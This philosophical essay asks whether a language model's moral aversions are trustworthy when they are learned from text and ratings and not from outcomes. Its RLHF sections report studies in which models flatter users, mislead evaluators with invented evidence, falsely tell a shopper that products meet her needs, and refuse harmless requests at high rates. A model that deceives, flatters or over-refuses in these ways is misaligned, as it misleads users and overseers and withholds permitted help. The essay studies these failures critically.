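With contrived cases, the result depends on which acts one counts. Among all human acts, an aversion to violence has a high ratio, because most violent acts are harmful and most other acts are not. Among deliberate killings alone, it might arise for 95 per cent of those that do more harm than good and for 95 per cent of the rare ones that do more good than harm. The ratio is then 1, so the aversion can't pick out the exceptions. It can still remind people how rare the exceptions are, which helps someone who merely believes that killing one person will save five, since such beliefs are often mistaken. The reminder doesn't help in the footbridge case, which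 stipulates that the belief is true.

All of this assumes that the aversion should detect harm. Someone who thinks deliberate killing is wrong even when it saves more lives would test whether the aversion detects wrong acts, and would count the push from the footbridge as one. They would then see a correct detection where Greene sees a false alarm. More information about outcomes could not show which of them is right.

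## The view that the defence lapses without outcome feedback

The defenders of moral intuition were writing about people. Joined to the facts of model training, their case gives the following argument:

1. Defenders credit a moral aversion because outcomes correct the learning that produced it.
2. Outcomes do not correct the training that gives a language model its moral aversions.
3. So a language model's moral aversions earn no credit from this defence.

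### Why correction matters

Railton thinks that people constantly form expectations from their picture of the social world, and that they learn throughout life from the gaps between what they expected and what happened. He traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs go beyond past experience and that later successes and failures strengthen or weaken them. An aversion formed this way deserves some trust because it could have turned out differently if the facts had been different. An aversion that nothing could have corrected might feel just as strong, but we would not have this reason to trust it.

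On Railton's account, people can learn from outcomes they neither cause nor suffer. He says that much learning comes from observing others, and that sympathy lets people simulate what an act is like for someone else. A child can learn from seeing another child fall down the stairs after a shove. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the consequences of hitting can't correct a model's rating of it, which is a stronger claim than that the model has never hit anybody.

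### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, and still felt sure after figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

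First, the environment must be regular, so that identifiable cues are reliably related to later events or to the outcomes of actions. Burning buildings and sick infants meet this condition, but share prices and long-range politics do not. Second, the person must have had a chance to learn the regularities through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists livestock judges among the professionals with real expertise and court judges among those who performed poorly.

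For everyday acts, the regularity condition is easy for a model to meet. Hitting people usually hurts them, whether the learner is a person or a model, and the text that models learn from is regular too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used a simple linear method to recover broad categories of moral concern from a network's internal activity. This suggests that models can form moral abstractions from text without explicit moral teaching, although the paper also warns that these representations can be brittle.

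But the regularities in text connect words with other words. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models may absorb associations between emotional cues and moral verdicts, because the people who wrote the text were judging emotionally. A model could learn that writers condemn whatever they describe with disgust, but this would help it detect harm only to the extent that the writers' disgust corresponds to harm.

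The opportunity to learn is the harder condition to meet. A model gets far more practice than any nurse, and its feedback is rapid and unequivocal, because each predicted word brings an exact penalty. But the penalty depends only on which word the writer used. Delphi, a system described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is a clear example. Its developers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. These judgments can teach a system which verdicts people give, but not whether the acts they condemned did any harm.

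The nurse who recognized sepsis had test results to learn from. A trainee who heard her colleagues' opinion of every baby but never saw a test result might come to match their opinions very closely, including the mistaken ones, and she would have no way of telling which were mistaken.

Preference tuning doesn't supply the missing outcome feedback. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that human raters judge a system's actions "in absence of their consequences". In one example, an expert assesses a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, when the system could have learned from whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. They make an exception for systems that run code and observe the result. They argue that such ratings limit what a system can achieve. They don't discuss moral aversions, but their description of the ratings also applies to ratings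 of moral answers.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what can go wrong when ratings come before outcomes. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features, and another language model stood in for the human raters. Separately from the ratings, the researchers scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that lacked what the shopper required scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised the shoppers' satisfaction, but the purchase score fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper that two products had the screen resolution she required, though neither did. When the rater saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and the purchase score both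 rose.

The experiment used small models giving shopping advice, so it is only indirect evidence about moral aversions. It does show that approval is a poor substitute for outcomes when raters have to guess them. Raters judging a verdict on the footbridge case couldn't even solve this by waiting, because nobody gets pushed and there is no outcome to see.

The strongest objection to the claim about training is that models read about outcomes. A defender could say that reading a good account of a fall is not so different from watching one. But models are trained in the same way on true and invented reports, so outcomes can influence a model only through what people write and approve.

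### If an act stopped being harmful

Suppose that hitting people stopped hurting or injuring them, but people still wrote the same things about it and gave the same ratings. Training on the same text and ratings, from the same random starting point, would produce the same network, so the model would condemn hitting as before.

A person could learn about the change, though not necessarily quickly. Suppose someone rates hitting at −10 and updates it by the rule for cached values, with a learning rate of 0.3. The rating would rise to −7 after one harmless blow, about −1.7 after five, and about −0.3 after ten. But an adult who avoids hitting would keep the old rating until he knocked into someone by accident or noticed children fighting without tears.

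Nor can people fairly be expected to detect a change that left everything they perceive the same, since no learner could. People have the advantage over language models because they perceive cries and bruises, which could hardly stay the same if hitting stopped hurting. The text that models learn from could stay the same for years, since writers often repeat what earlier writers said.

Such a change would make the model's aversion less informative without altering any verdict. The earlier 80/20 aversion has a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 100 acts, half of them harmful, it arises for 40 harmful acts and 10 harmless ones. If 20 of those 40 acts became harmless, the aversion would arise for 20 of the 30 acts still harmful and 30 of the 70 harmless ones, and the ratio would drop to about 1.6.

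Nobody can run this test on the world, but researchers can change what a prompt says about consequences. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on the same dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. The decisions agreed in 73 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, changed its decision on about 12 of 98 dilemmas. Agreement may have been high because the added description often spelled out what the dilemma already implied, rather than because the models were indifferent to outcomes. The decisions that changed suggest that a model can take account of stated consequences, but they don't show that outcomes corrected its aversions during training.

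The natural reply to the thought experiment is that the text would change. People would notice that hitting had become harmless and write about it, raters would revise their preferences, and later models would learn from both. Silver and Sutton give an example that supports this reply, although they use it to argue that a system without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. They suggest that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's physics. The later system would be better because people had run experiments in the meantime and written down the results.

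This reply works for moral aversions only if people keep having the relevant experience. If everyone avoids an act, nobody discovers that it has become harmless, so a strong aversion makes the evidence against it harder to find. Relying on models could make this worse. Kahneman and Klein say that people must keep monitoring any algorithm that replaces human judgment, in case conditions change, and they cite evidence that human operators become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

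People must also report outcomes honestly. Someone who finds that a condemned act did no harm may keep quiet for fear of disapproval, whereas repeating the condemnation carries no such risk. Old text also stays in circulation. The rule for cached values gives recent outcomes the most weight, but next-word prediction does not inherently give more weight to recent text. If 90 older passages condemn an act and 10 newer ones describe it as harmless, a network that ignored their dates would fit them best by giving condemnation a 90 per cent probability. A network can learn that opinion has changed only if the text gives some sign of when each passage was written.

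Finally, developers have to retrain or replace the model, because otherwise its stored ratings stay as they were when training ended. All these requirements are easiest to meet for common acts with quick, visible effects that people discuss freely, and much harder to meet for rare or taboo acts. Where they are met, people notice the outcomes, which can then correct the aversions of successive models. In those cases, the claim that outcomes do not correct a model's training is true of each model alone but misleading about the whole process.

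### A lapsed defence is not a debunking

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the absence of outcome feedback removes a reason to trust a model's aversion. To give a reason for distrust, a critic would need evidence that the training makes the aversion go wrong. Similarly, an employer who learns that an applicant's glowing reference was written about someone else loses a reason to hire her but gains no reason to think her incompetent.

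The term "evolutionary debunking" is similarly ambiguous. Vavova (2014) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* that it covers importantly different kinds of attack. The debunker in Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* claims that we have no reason to think the forces that shaped our evaluative attitudes would track the truth. The debunker in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* makes the stronger claim that science gives us good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. The argument from missing feedback can support only the weaker kind of claim.

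Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor whose intuitions deserved active distrust. In the early twentieth century, he often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. By contrast, if a doctor never learned what became of his patients, we would have no particular reason to trust his hunches, but we wouldn't yet know that they were wrong.

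Evidence that training misleads might show that an aversion's likelihood ratio is 1 or lower, whereas a lapsed defence leaves the ratio unknown. Suppose someone thinks a model's aversion is equally likely to be an informative kind, which arises for 80 per cent of harmful acts and 20 per cent of harmless ones, or a useless kind, which arises for half of each. They should then expect the aversion for 65 per cent of harmful acts and 35 per cent of harmless ones. If an act was otherwise as likely to be harmful as not, the aversion would raise the chance of harm from 50 to 65 per cent. An aversion of unknown reliability can therefore be worth some attention, though how much depends on what else one knows about it.

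An aversion can also be accurate when its holder has no warrant for it. *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism* gives the example of Jones, who believes that it rained in France today. It did rain heavily, but Jones didn't see it or learn of it from any reliable source, so his belief is true by coincidence. Kahneman and Klein similarly say that a valid intuition formed without an opportunity to learn can only be a "lucky accident" or magic.

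However, a study they describe in the same paper shows that accuracy without feedback need not be luck. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same information. The formulas had no outcome feedback, and their accuracy came from whatever was sound in the clinicians' judgments.

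### Whose history counts

The argument therefore works only if the holder of a moral aversion must have learned from outcomes for the aversion to deserve credit. A model's aversions would then deserve none. The conclusion doesn't follow if it is enough that the people the aversion came from learned from outcomes.

Kahneman and Klein advise anyone evaluating a judgment to look at the judge's own history of learning the rules of the environment. This makes sense for professionals who will face new cases. Klein regards the ability to recognize an anomalous situation as one sign of real expertise. A trainee who has only adopted an experienced nurse's verdicts might agree with her about ordinary cases but miss the unusual one.

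Greene has doubts about moral intuition, but he says it would be a mistake to praise only the intuitions that people acquired through their own learning. An animal born with a fear of its predators benefits from its ancestors' trial and error, which may serve it better than anything it could learn from its own limited experience. Allman and Woodward also accept that other people's accounts can support an intuition. If we credited only intuitions learned from the holder's own experience, we could not credit many human aversions, including the aversion to incest, which Greene traces mainly to evolutionary and cultural experience.

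This makes the requirement look too strict, but the source's history supports an aversion only if the process that passes it on preserves its connection with outcomes. Outcomes help select inherited fears, because animals that don't fear their predators tend to leave fewer descendants. They select text much more weakly. A false account of an act's consequences can stay in print as long as a true one, and a rater who prefers a bad answer usually never meets the person it would harm. Anyone who defends a model's aversion by appealing to its human sources' experience must therefore show that what people write and approve reflects what they have learned from outcomes.

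## The view that learning from text and ratings strengthens the debunking

A debunker will reply that what people write and approve of depends on much besides outcomes. A lack of feedback alone doesn't justify active distrust, so the debunker has to identify an influence that makes an aversion more or less likely whether or not the act is harmful. According to Greene, human learning already includes one, because groups reward members for condemning whatever the group condemns. The debunker claims that text and ratings pass this influence on to language models and add others, which would make a model's aversions less trustworthy than the human aversions it learned from.

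Suppose the trainee nurse who never saw a test result also had colleagues who praised her for sounding calm. Her opinions would gradually become more reassuring, whether the baby was sick or healthy. That would give us a reason to distrust her opinions beyond the missing test results.

### What people choose to write about

People are more likely to write about some acts than others. A lie that hurts nobody is rarely mentioned, while one that ends a marriage may turn up in a court record, a novel or a plea for advice. Suppose people tell 1,000 lies of some kind and 100 end badly. If people write about half of those 100 and one in fifty of the other 900, the text will describe 50 lies that ended badly and 18 that didn't. Someone who treated the text as a representative sample would think that such lies end badly about 74 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

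Selective reporting exaggerates the danger of lying but may leave the ranking of different kinds of lie intact. If another kind of lie ends badly 60 per cent of the time, the same reporting habits would make that look like 97 per cent, so the worse kind would still look worse. But a learner that condemned whatever seemed to end badly more often than not would condemn both kinds and no longer distinguish between them. The ranking itself can be wrong if reporting depends on something other than harm. For example, people may write much more about the rare disasters that follow taboo acts than about the common disasters that follow respectable ones.

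Writers also have reasons to condemn an act that have little to do with its results. Public condemnation shows readers what sort of person the writer is, and it usually requires no sacrifice. It works just as well for a harmless act as for a harmful one if readers disapprove of both. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the condemnation whether or not the act is harmful.

These habits are plausible, but how strongly they shape moral text is much less certain. Some indirect evidence comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 4,000 of its posts. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models were more likely than average to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse the poster if it mentioned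 a husband, boyfriend or mother. The forum's own verdicts show a weaker version of the same pattern. Having a girlfriend rather than a boyfriend hardly settles whether someone did harm, so this looks like the kind of influence a debunker needs.

The same forum may be a counterexample to the idea that text always leans towards condemnation. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis that found the forum disproportionately clears the people who post there, although other critics consider the forum too harsh. Selection can distort text in either direction, so a debunker has to show which way it distorted the text behind the aversion in question.

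### What raters reward

Raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to rely on how it reads and what they already know. Their cached values help somewhat, because these values reflect some experience of what acts like hitting do. But a rating may also depend on the answer's tone, length and confidence, and on whether the rater agrees with it, and the training program has no information about which of these influenced the rating.

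A slight tilt in raters' choices can grow during tuning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this happens. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference tuning.) In their idealized version, tuning reweights every possible answer by its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose that 60 per cent of the time, raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects him. The gap between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share the other, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before tuning will agree about 39 per cent of the time when β is 1. When β is 3, it will agree about 59 per cent of the time,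 so the raters' mild preference will have turned a model that usually corrected people into one that usually agrees with them.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real scores are higher for replies that agree with the user. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, collected 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available scoring networks. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer endorsed the mistake more often on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others.

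This result supports both sides. The same ratings teach a model to flatter people on some questions and correct them on others, so this kind of filter can remove error as well as add it. But across all the questions in the study, a preference-tuned model endorsed mistakes more often than the version without preference tuning. The questions also had factual answers that a rater could know or look up, which moral questions often lack.

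An earlier experiment compared people's approval directly with correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two scoring networks, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they based the reward on only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried evaluator. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The researchers could check these judgments against an answer key for the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

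Tuning raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. On items that the models got wrong both before and after tuning, the evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41 to 65 per cent with the first scoring network, from 47 to 70 per cent with the second, and from 30 to 48 per cent for programs. The tuned question-answering models had become better at inventing convincing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

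In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself. The resulting models were right more often, and when they were wrong they misled people far less. The problem therefore came from the reward, not the tuning method. Developers can't fix it the same way for moral answers, because they have no answer key that everyone accepts.

### Approval in moral advice

People who ask for moral advice are often asking about their own conduct, which gives them an extra reason to approve of answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by people the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

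The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some participants received replies that took their side and others did not. In both experiments, people rated the side-taking replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. These replies also left them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. If ratings like these are used in preference tuning, they will reward a model for excusing its user, and the other party to the conflict doesn't rate the reply.

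It is less clear that the ratings used in tuning have this tilt. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public collections of preference data. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and hedging, but were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the situation. The comparison did not cover whether replies said the user was in the right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that such scores count warmth as sycophancy. The objection is fair, since a reply can comfort someone and still tell him that he behaved badly. There is other evidence of a tilt, though. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and proposes that a rater's state at the time adds a further bias.

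Researchers can avoid the problem of warmth by describing one conflict to a model twice, once from each side. A model that tells both parties they are right has judged inconsistently, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) regards this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that a small model sided with both parties in about 45 per cent of cases. They then rewarded the model for moral arguments that it judged good itself. It began to use words like "must" and "should" more often, but still sided with both parties in 44 per cent of cases. These verdicts depend on who is asking, so the model can't simply be repeating a stored rating of the act.

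Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers in 40 per cent of cases when told that the right one was favoured, and gave up right answers in 32 per cent when told that a wrong one was. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent, so endorsement was as likely to move the models away from the benchmark's answers as towards them.

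This evidence is weaker than it appears, because without any pressure the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. A model that can't identify the right answer can't be expected to yield only to pressure towards it. Even where the models were confident and agreed with the benchmark, though, they changed 41 per cent of their moral answers under misleading pressure, compared with 19 per cent of their factual ones. But the pressure in this experiment came from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that approval during tuning has the same effect.

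### An over-cautious filter

The invented 80/20 aversion, with its likelihood ratio of 4, can illustrate how much such influences could weaken an aversion as evidence. Suppose tuning leaves a model averse in 90 per cent of the cases where people are averse and 50 per cent of the cases where they are not.

Out of 100 harmful acts, people are averse to 80. The model is averse to 72 of those and to 10 of the other 20, for a total of 82. Out of 100 harmless acts, people are averse to 20. The model is averse to 18 of those and to 40 of the other 80, for a total of 58. The ratio of harmful to harmless acts that cause aversion is therefore 4 for people and about 1.4 for the model. If an act is as likely to be harmful as not, people's aversion raises the chance that it is harmful to 80 per cent, but the model's raises it only to about 59 per cent.

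The arithmetic also supports a stronger argument for the debunker. If the model's only information about harm is whether people are averse, the ratio can't exceed 4, whatever the two percentages are. A filter that adds no information of its own can preserve or reduce the human aversion's value as evidence, but can't increase it.

These figures are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers would need to measure how often a model is averse to acts that people are averse to, and how often it is averse to acts that people are not. They would need both measurements before and after tuning to tell what the tuning changed. They would also need an independent record of which acts did more harm than good, to test the calculation's assumption that the model's departures from human opinion are unrelated to harm.

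The assumption may well be wrong, because raters have experience of their own and can know things that the raw text leaves out. Suppose the text presents cruelty to outsiders as a joke, so that an untuned model is averse to only 60 per cent of harmful acts and 20 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of 3. If the raters' disapproval corrects this by making the model averse to half of the harmful acts it had missed, without adding false alarms, the model will be averse to 80 per cent of harmful acts and the ratio will rise to 4.

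*Social Sycophancy* reports rates similar to the two percentages in the example. When the eight models had to give a one-word verdict, they blamed the poster in 56 per cent of the cases where the forum did and in 25 per cent of the cases where it did not. The table applies these rates, and those of two individual models, to the invented 80/20 aversion.

| | Averse where people are | Averse where people are not | Averse to harmful acts | Averse to harmless acts | Ratio |
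|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (invented) | – | – | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Over-cautious filter (invented) | 90% | 50% | 82% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Lenient filter (invented) | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Average of eight models | 56% | 25% | 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 39% | 14% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 47% | 75% | 54% | 1.4 |

The last three rows are only illustrations. They treat the forum's verdicts as the 80/20 aversion and count every disagreement as the model's error, though some of the errors must be the forum's. They also describe finished models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the text. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that different companies' models weigh moral concerns in systematically different ways. Its author thinks these differences are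 consistent with tuning as their origin but can't show that tuning caused them.

The lenient filter in the table shows why sycophancy doesn't easily support this debunker's case. If a model stays silent about half of the acts people condemn, and never objects to an act that people accept, its objections keep the full ratio of 4. But its silence becomes weaker evidence that an act is harmless. If harmful and harmless acts are equally common, 20 per cent of the acts that people don't object to are harmful, compared with 40 per cent for the lenient model. On average, the models in *Social Sycophancy* also erred more often by excusing people whom the forum blamed than by blaming people whom it cleared. Evidence that models flatter their users is therefore mainly a reason to distrust their excuses. An aversion that a model expresses when its user would like to hear the opposite may deserve extra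 weight.

Research on refusals supplies some of the evidence of false alarms that the debunker needs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" One model, trained on refusals that opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests and about 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace such errors to harmless phrases in the harmful examples, which models learn to associate with refusal.

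Kim and Kim also found a partial remedy. When they removed the stock apology and kept the reasons, the same model refused only about 35 per cent of the look-alikes, and the ratio rose to just under 3. When the reasons explained what was wrong with the particular request, it refused about 25 per cent, and the ratio reached about 3.8. In every version, it refused at least 94 per cent of harmful requests. It had no outcome feedback in any version, so its over-caution depended heavily on the form of the lesson and was not an inevitable result of learning second-hand.

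Refusing a request differs from being averse to an act, and these models learned from example answers rather than from raters' choices. Kim and Kim also tested look-alikes that other researchers had chosen because they resemble harmful requests, so the ratio for everyday requests is probably much higher. The experiment shows that an over-cautious filter can exist, but the 50 per cent in the invented example is still a guess.

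Even a large distortion in one domain need not spread to others. A model that is averse to the word "shoot" in a question about photography may still be right about betrayal. To debunk a particular aversion, one has to show that the distorting influence affects it. This looks difficult for the aversion to hitting people. Writers and raters may condemn hitting partly for show, but most of them also know that it hurts, so both influences lead to the same judgment.

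The footbridge case is more exposed to debunking. The person asking about it usually has no conduct to defend, so flattery probably matters little. But a reply that calmly recommends killing a man may sound callous to a rater even when the case guarantees that five others will live, and no later event can show her that the tone misled her. Kim and Flanigan cite research that found an exaggerated omission bias in models' moral decisions, as one would expect if raters had rewarded replies that avoid recommending harmful acts.

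## The view that copying passes on the reliability of human values

Greene concedes part of the case for copied aversions, since he holds that an animal's inborn fear of its predators draws on its ancestors' trial and error. In the sense that matters to him, every intuition is learned, and individual learning, culture and genes differ only in their time scales and in how they pass lessons on. If that fear can be smart in an animal that has never met a predator, then an aversion to hitting people could be smart in a model that has never seen anyone hit.

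Greene says that tracing the footbridge judgments to a person's own learning may not do much to vindicate them. On his account, good data and a good trainer have to shape an aversion at some point, but it matters little whether this happens in the holder's lifetime. A defender of copied aversions only has to add that the copying preserved the result.

Greene also compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible. He notes that the comparison is slightly misleading for people, because a camera's settings are fixed at the factory, while people's keep changing as they learn. It suits a trained language model better. A new camera can take a good portrait if its makers tested the settings on other cameras. Its owner has no reason to mind that the settings did not come from this camera's own use, but does have reason to ask what kinds of photograph the makers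 tested.

### What testimony passes on

Philosophers have long debated a similar kind of second-hand learning, which is learning from testimony, or what people tell each other. Much of what anyone knows about history or science comes from testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts the view that a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it with the view that testimony can give hearers knowledge that the speaker lacks.

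The philosopher Tyler Burge defended a version of this view in 1993. As *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) summarizes it, the psychological processes behind communication only preserve beliefs, as memory does in a long proof. Someone working on line 40 needs memory to keep line 3 available, but memory adds nothing to the case for the theorem. If text preserves moral beliefs in this way, the warrant people gained from seeing bruises and tears would reach the model intact.

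This picture is hard to apply to a model. Burge holds that the justification of a preserved belief doesn't depend on how reliable the preserving process is, whereas the main question about a model is how much its training loses. The encyclopedia also describes a difficulty with the related idea that hearers inherit the speaker's evidence. Two detectives tell you that exactly one person stole the curry. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other that it was Seth alone. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, but if you had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and no longer support that belief. A model learns from millions of writers, many of whom condemn the same act for incompatible reasons, so this difficulty would arise constantly.

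Jennifer Lackey's view fits a language model better. In her best-known example, a teacher called Stella believes in creationism but thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. She consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from her even though she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on the reliability of the speaker's statement rather than the speaker's state of mind.

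Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe a case in which students gain knowledge of a claim that nobody in the chain before them believes. The case answers the objection that the scientists behind Stella's books knew the truth and she only passed their knowledge on. Three devout physicists accept unconditional research funding, expecting to show that a certain particle doesn't appear. One of them observes it, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper. All three still reject the result on religious grounds, as does Stella, who teaches it. Because the methods were sound, her students come to know that the particle exists. Carter and Nickel add that a scientific instrument can give people knowledge by reporting its readings in ordinary language, even if we don't say that the instrument knows anything.

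If they are right, a model's aversion could be trustworthy whether or not the model believes anything. It could be trustworthy even if many of the writers it learned from condemned hitting only to impress their readers, as long as they would have written something else had hitting been harmless. Peter Graham, whom Carter and Nickel discuss, requires little more than this. On his view, even wind in the trees that happened to sound like speech could inform a listener, provided it wouldn't sound that way unless the message were true. Graham's condition allows no false alarms, but a less demanding version would require only a high likelihood ratio.

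Copying passes on reliability only if the source is reliable. Stella chose her books with care, while next-word prediction fits the network to whatever text it receives. In this respect a model is more like Quinn, another of Lackey's characters, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it but, according to Lackey, doesn't know it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind. A model may likewise not know that hitting is wrong. But anyone who heard about the move from Quinn would still have good reason to believe it, since Kevin is a good source on his own plans, and this weaker kind of trust is enough for the debate about aversions.

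It also matters little that no writer addressed the model. On one theory of testimony, a speaker's words justify belief because she assures a particular hearer that they are true. The encyclopedia reports the objection that an eavesdropper who overhears that an ice cream shop is open seems to have just as good a reason to believe it as the person addressed, if both have the same background information. A model that trusts no one in particular is in a similar position to the eavesdropper.

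Other philosophers say that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. A model in training has none, but the person who relies on it might. Those reasons would have to be specific to a topic, because testimony varies so much in quality. In the encyclopedia's example, friends are usually reliable about the music they like and often less so about politics. Similarly, someone could have good reason to trust a model's aversion to hitting but none to trust its aversion to a practice that religious groups disagree about.

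### Objections specific to moral testimony

Most people would readily believe a friend who says that animals can suffer, but many find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong purely because a friend says so. Sarah McGrath presents this as a puzzle for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates it with the example of Luc, who can learn that Tartu is in Estonia by asking someone he regards as an expert. If morality is also a matter of fact, it is unclear why relying on a moral expert should seem any worse.

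Perhaps it seems odd to defer to others on moral questions because moral experts are hard to find. Hills (2013) notes in *Moral Testimony* that there are no accredited ones and that people disagree a good deal about ethics. She doubts that this fully explains the oddity, because the same worry should make people distrust their own judgment, yet they still want to make up their own minds. The problem is serious for a model, though, because next-word prediction doesn't pick out the writers with good moral judgment, and a developer who wanted to do so would have to rely on their own moral judgment.

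*Moral Deference* offers a different explanation, which is that deferring on a moral question usually means deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are. This objection is weaker against a system trained on the judgments of a great many people. One peer's opinion gives you little reason to change your mind, but if a thousand peers judged independently and nearly all disagreed with you, that would be strong evidence that you were mistaken.

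Hills's explanation is that testimony can pass on a moral verdict but usually can't pass on moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and work out the verdict, and the reason for it, in a similar case. These abilities take practice. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly. That reason has no bearing on whether a model's aversion is informative, but she also says that understanding helps people make true judgments in new circumstances. A model that had copied only verdicts would lack that help with a case unlike those it had read about.

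However, the puzzle Hills discusses concerns "pure" moral testimony, which gives a verdict without reasons, and the human text used in pretraining is full of reasons as well as verdicts. The objection from understanding can't settle whether a model that has read those reasons can apply them to a new case, because that is an empirical question.

### How much a noisy copy keeps

In the running example, people are averse to 80 per cent of harmful acts and 20 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a model copies these reactions correctly 90 per cent of the time, missing one in ten of the aversions people have and acquiring an aversion in one in ten of the cases where they have none.

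People are averse to 80 out of 100 harmful acts. The model is averse to 72 of those 80 and to 2 of the other 20, or 74 in all. People are also averse to 20 out of 100 harmless acts, and the model is averse to 18 of those 20 and to 8 of the other 80, or 26 in all. The ratio of the aversion rate for harmful acts to the rate for harmless acts is therefore 4 for people and about 2.8 for the model. If harmful and harmless acts are equally common, the model's aversion to an act raises the chance that it is harmful from 50 to 74 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a human aversion. If only one act in ten is harmful, the model's aversion raises the chance from 10 to about 24 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a human aversion.

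So a fairly careless copy keeps most of the original's value. All of the loss comes from the aversions that the model adds, because dropping aversions at random, as the lenient filter did, leaves the ratio at 4.

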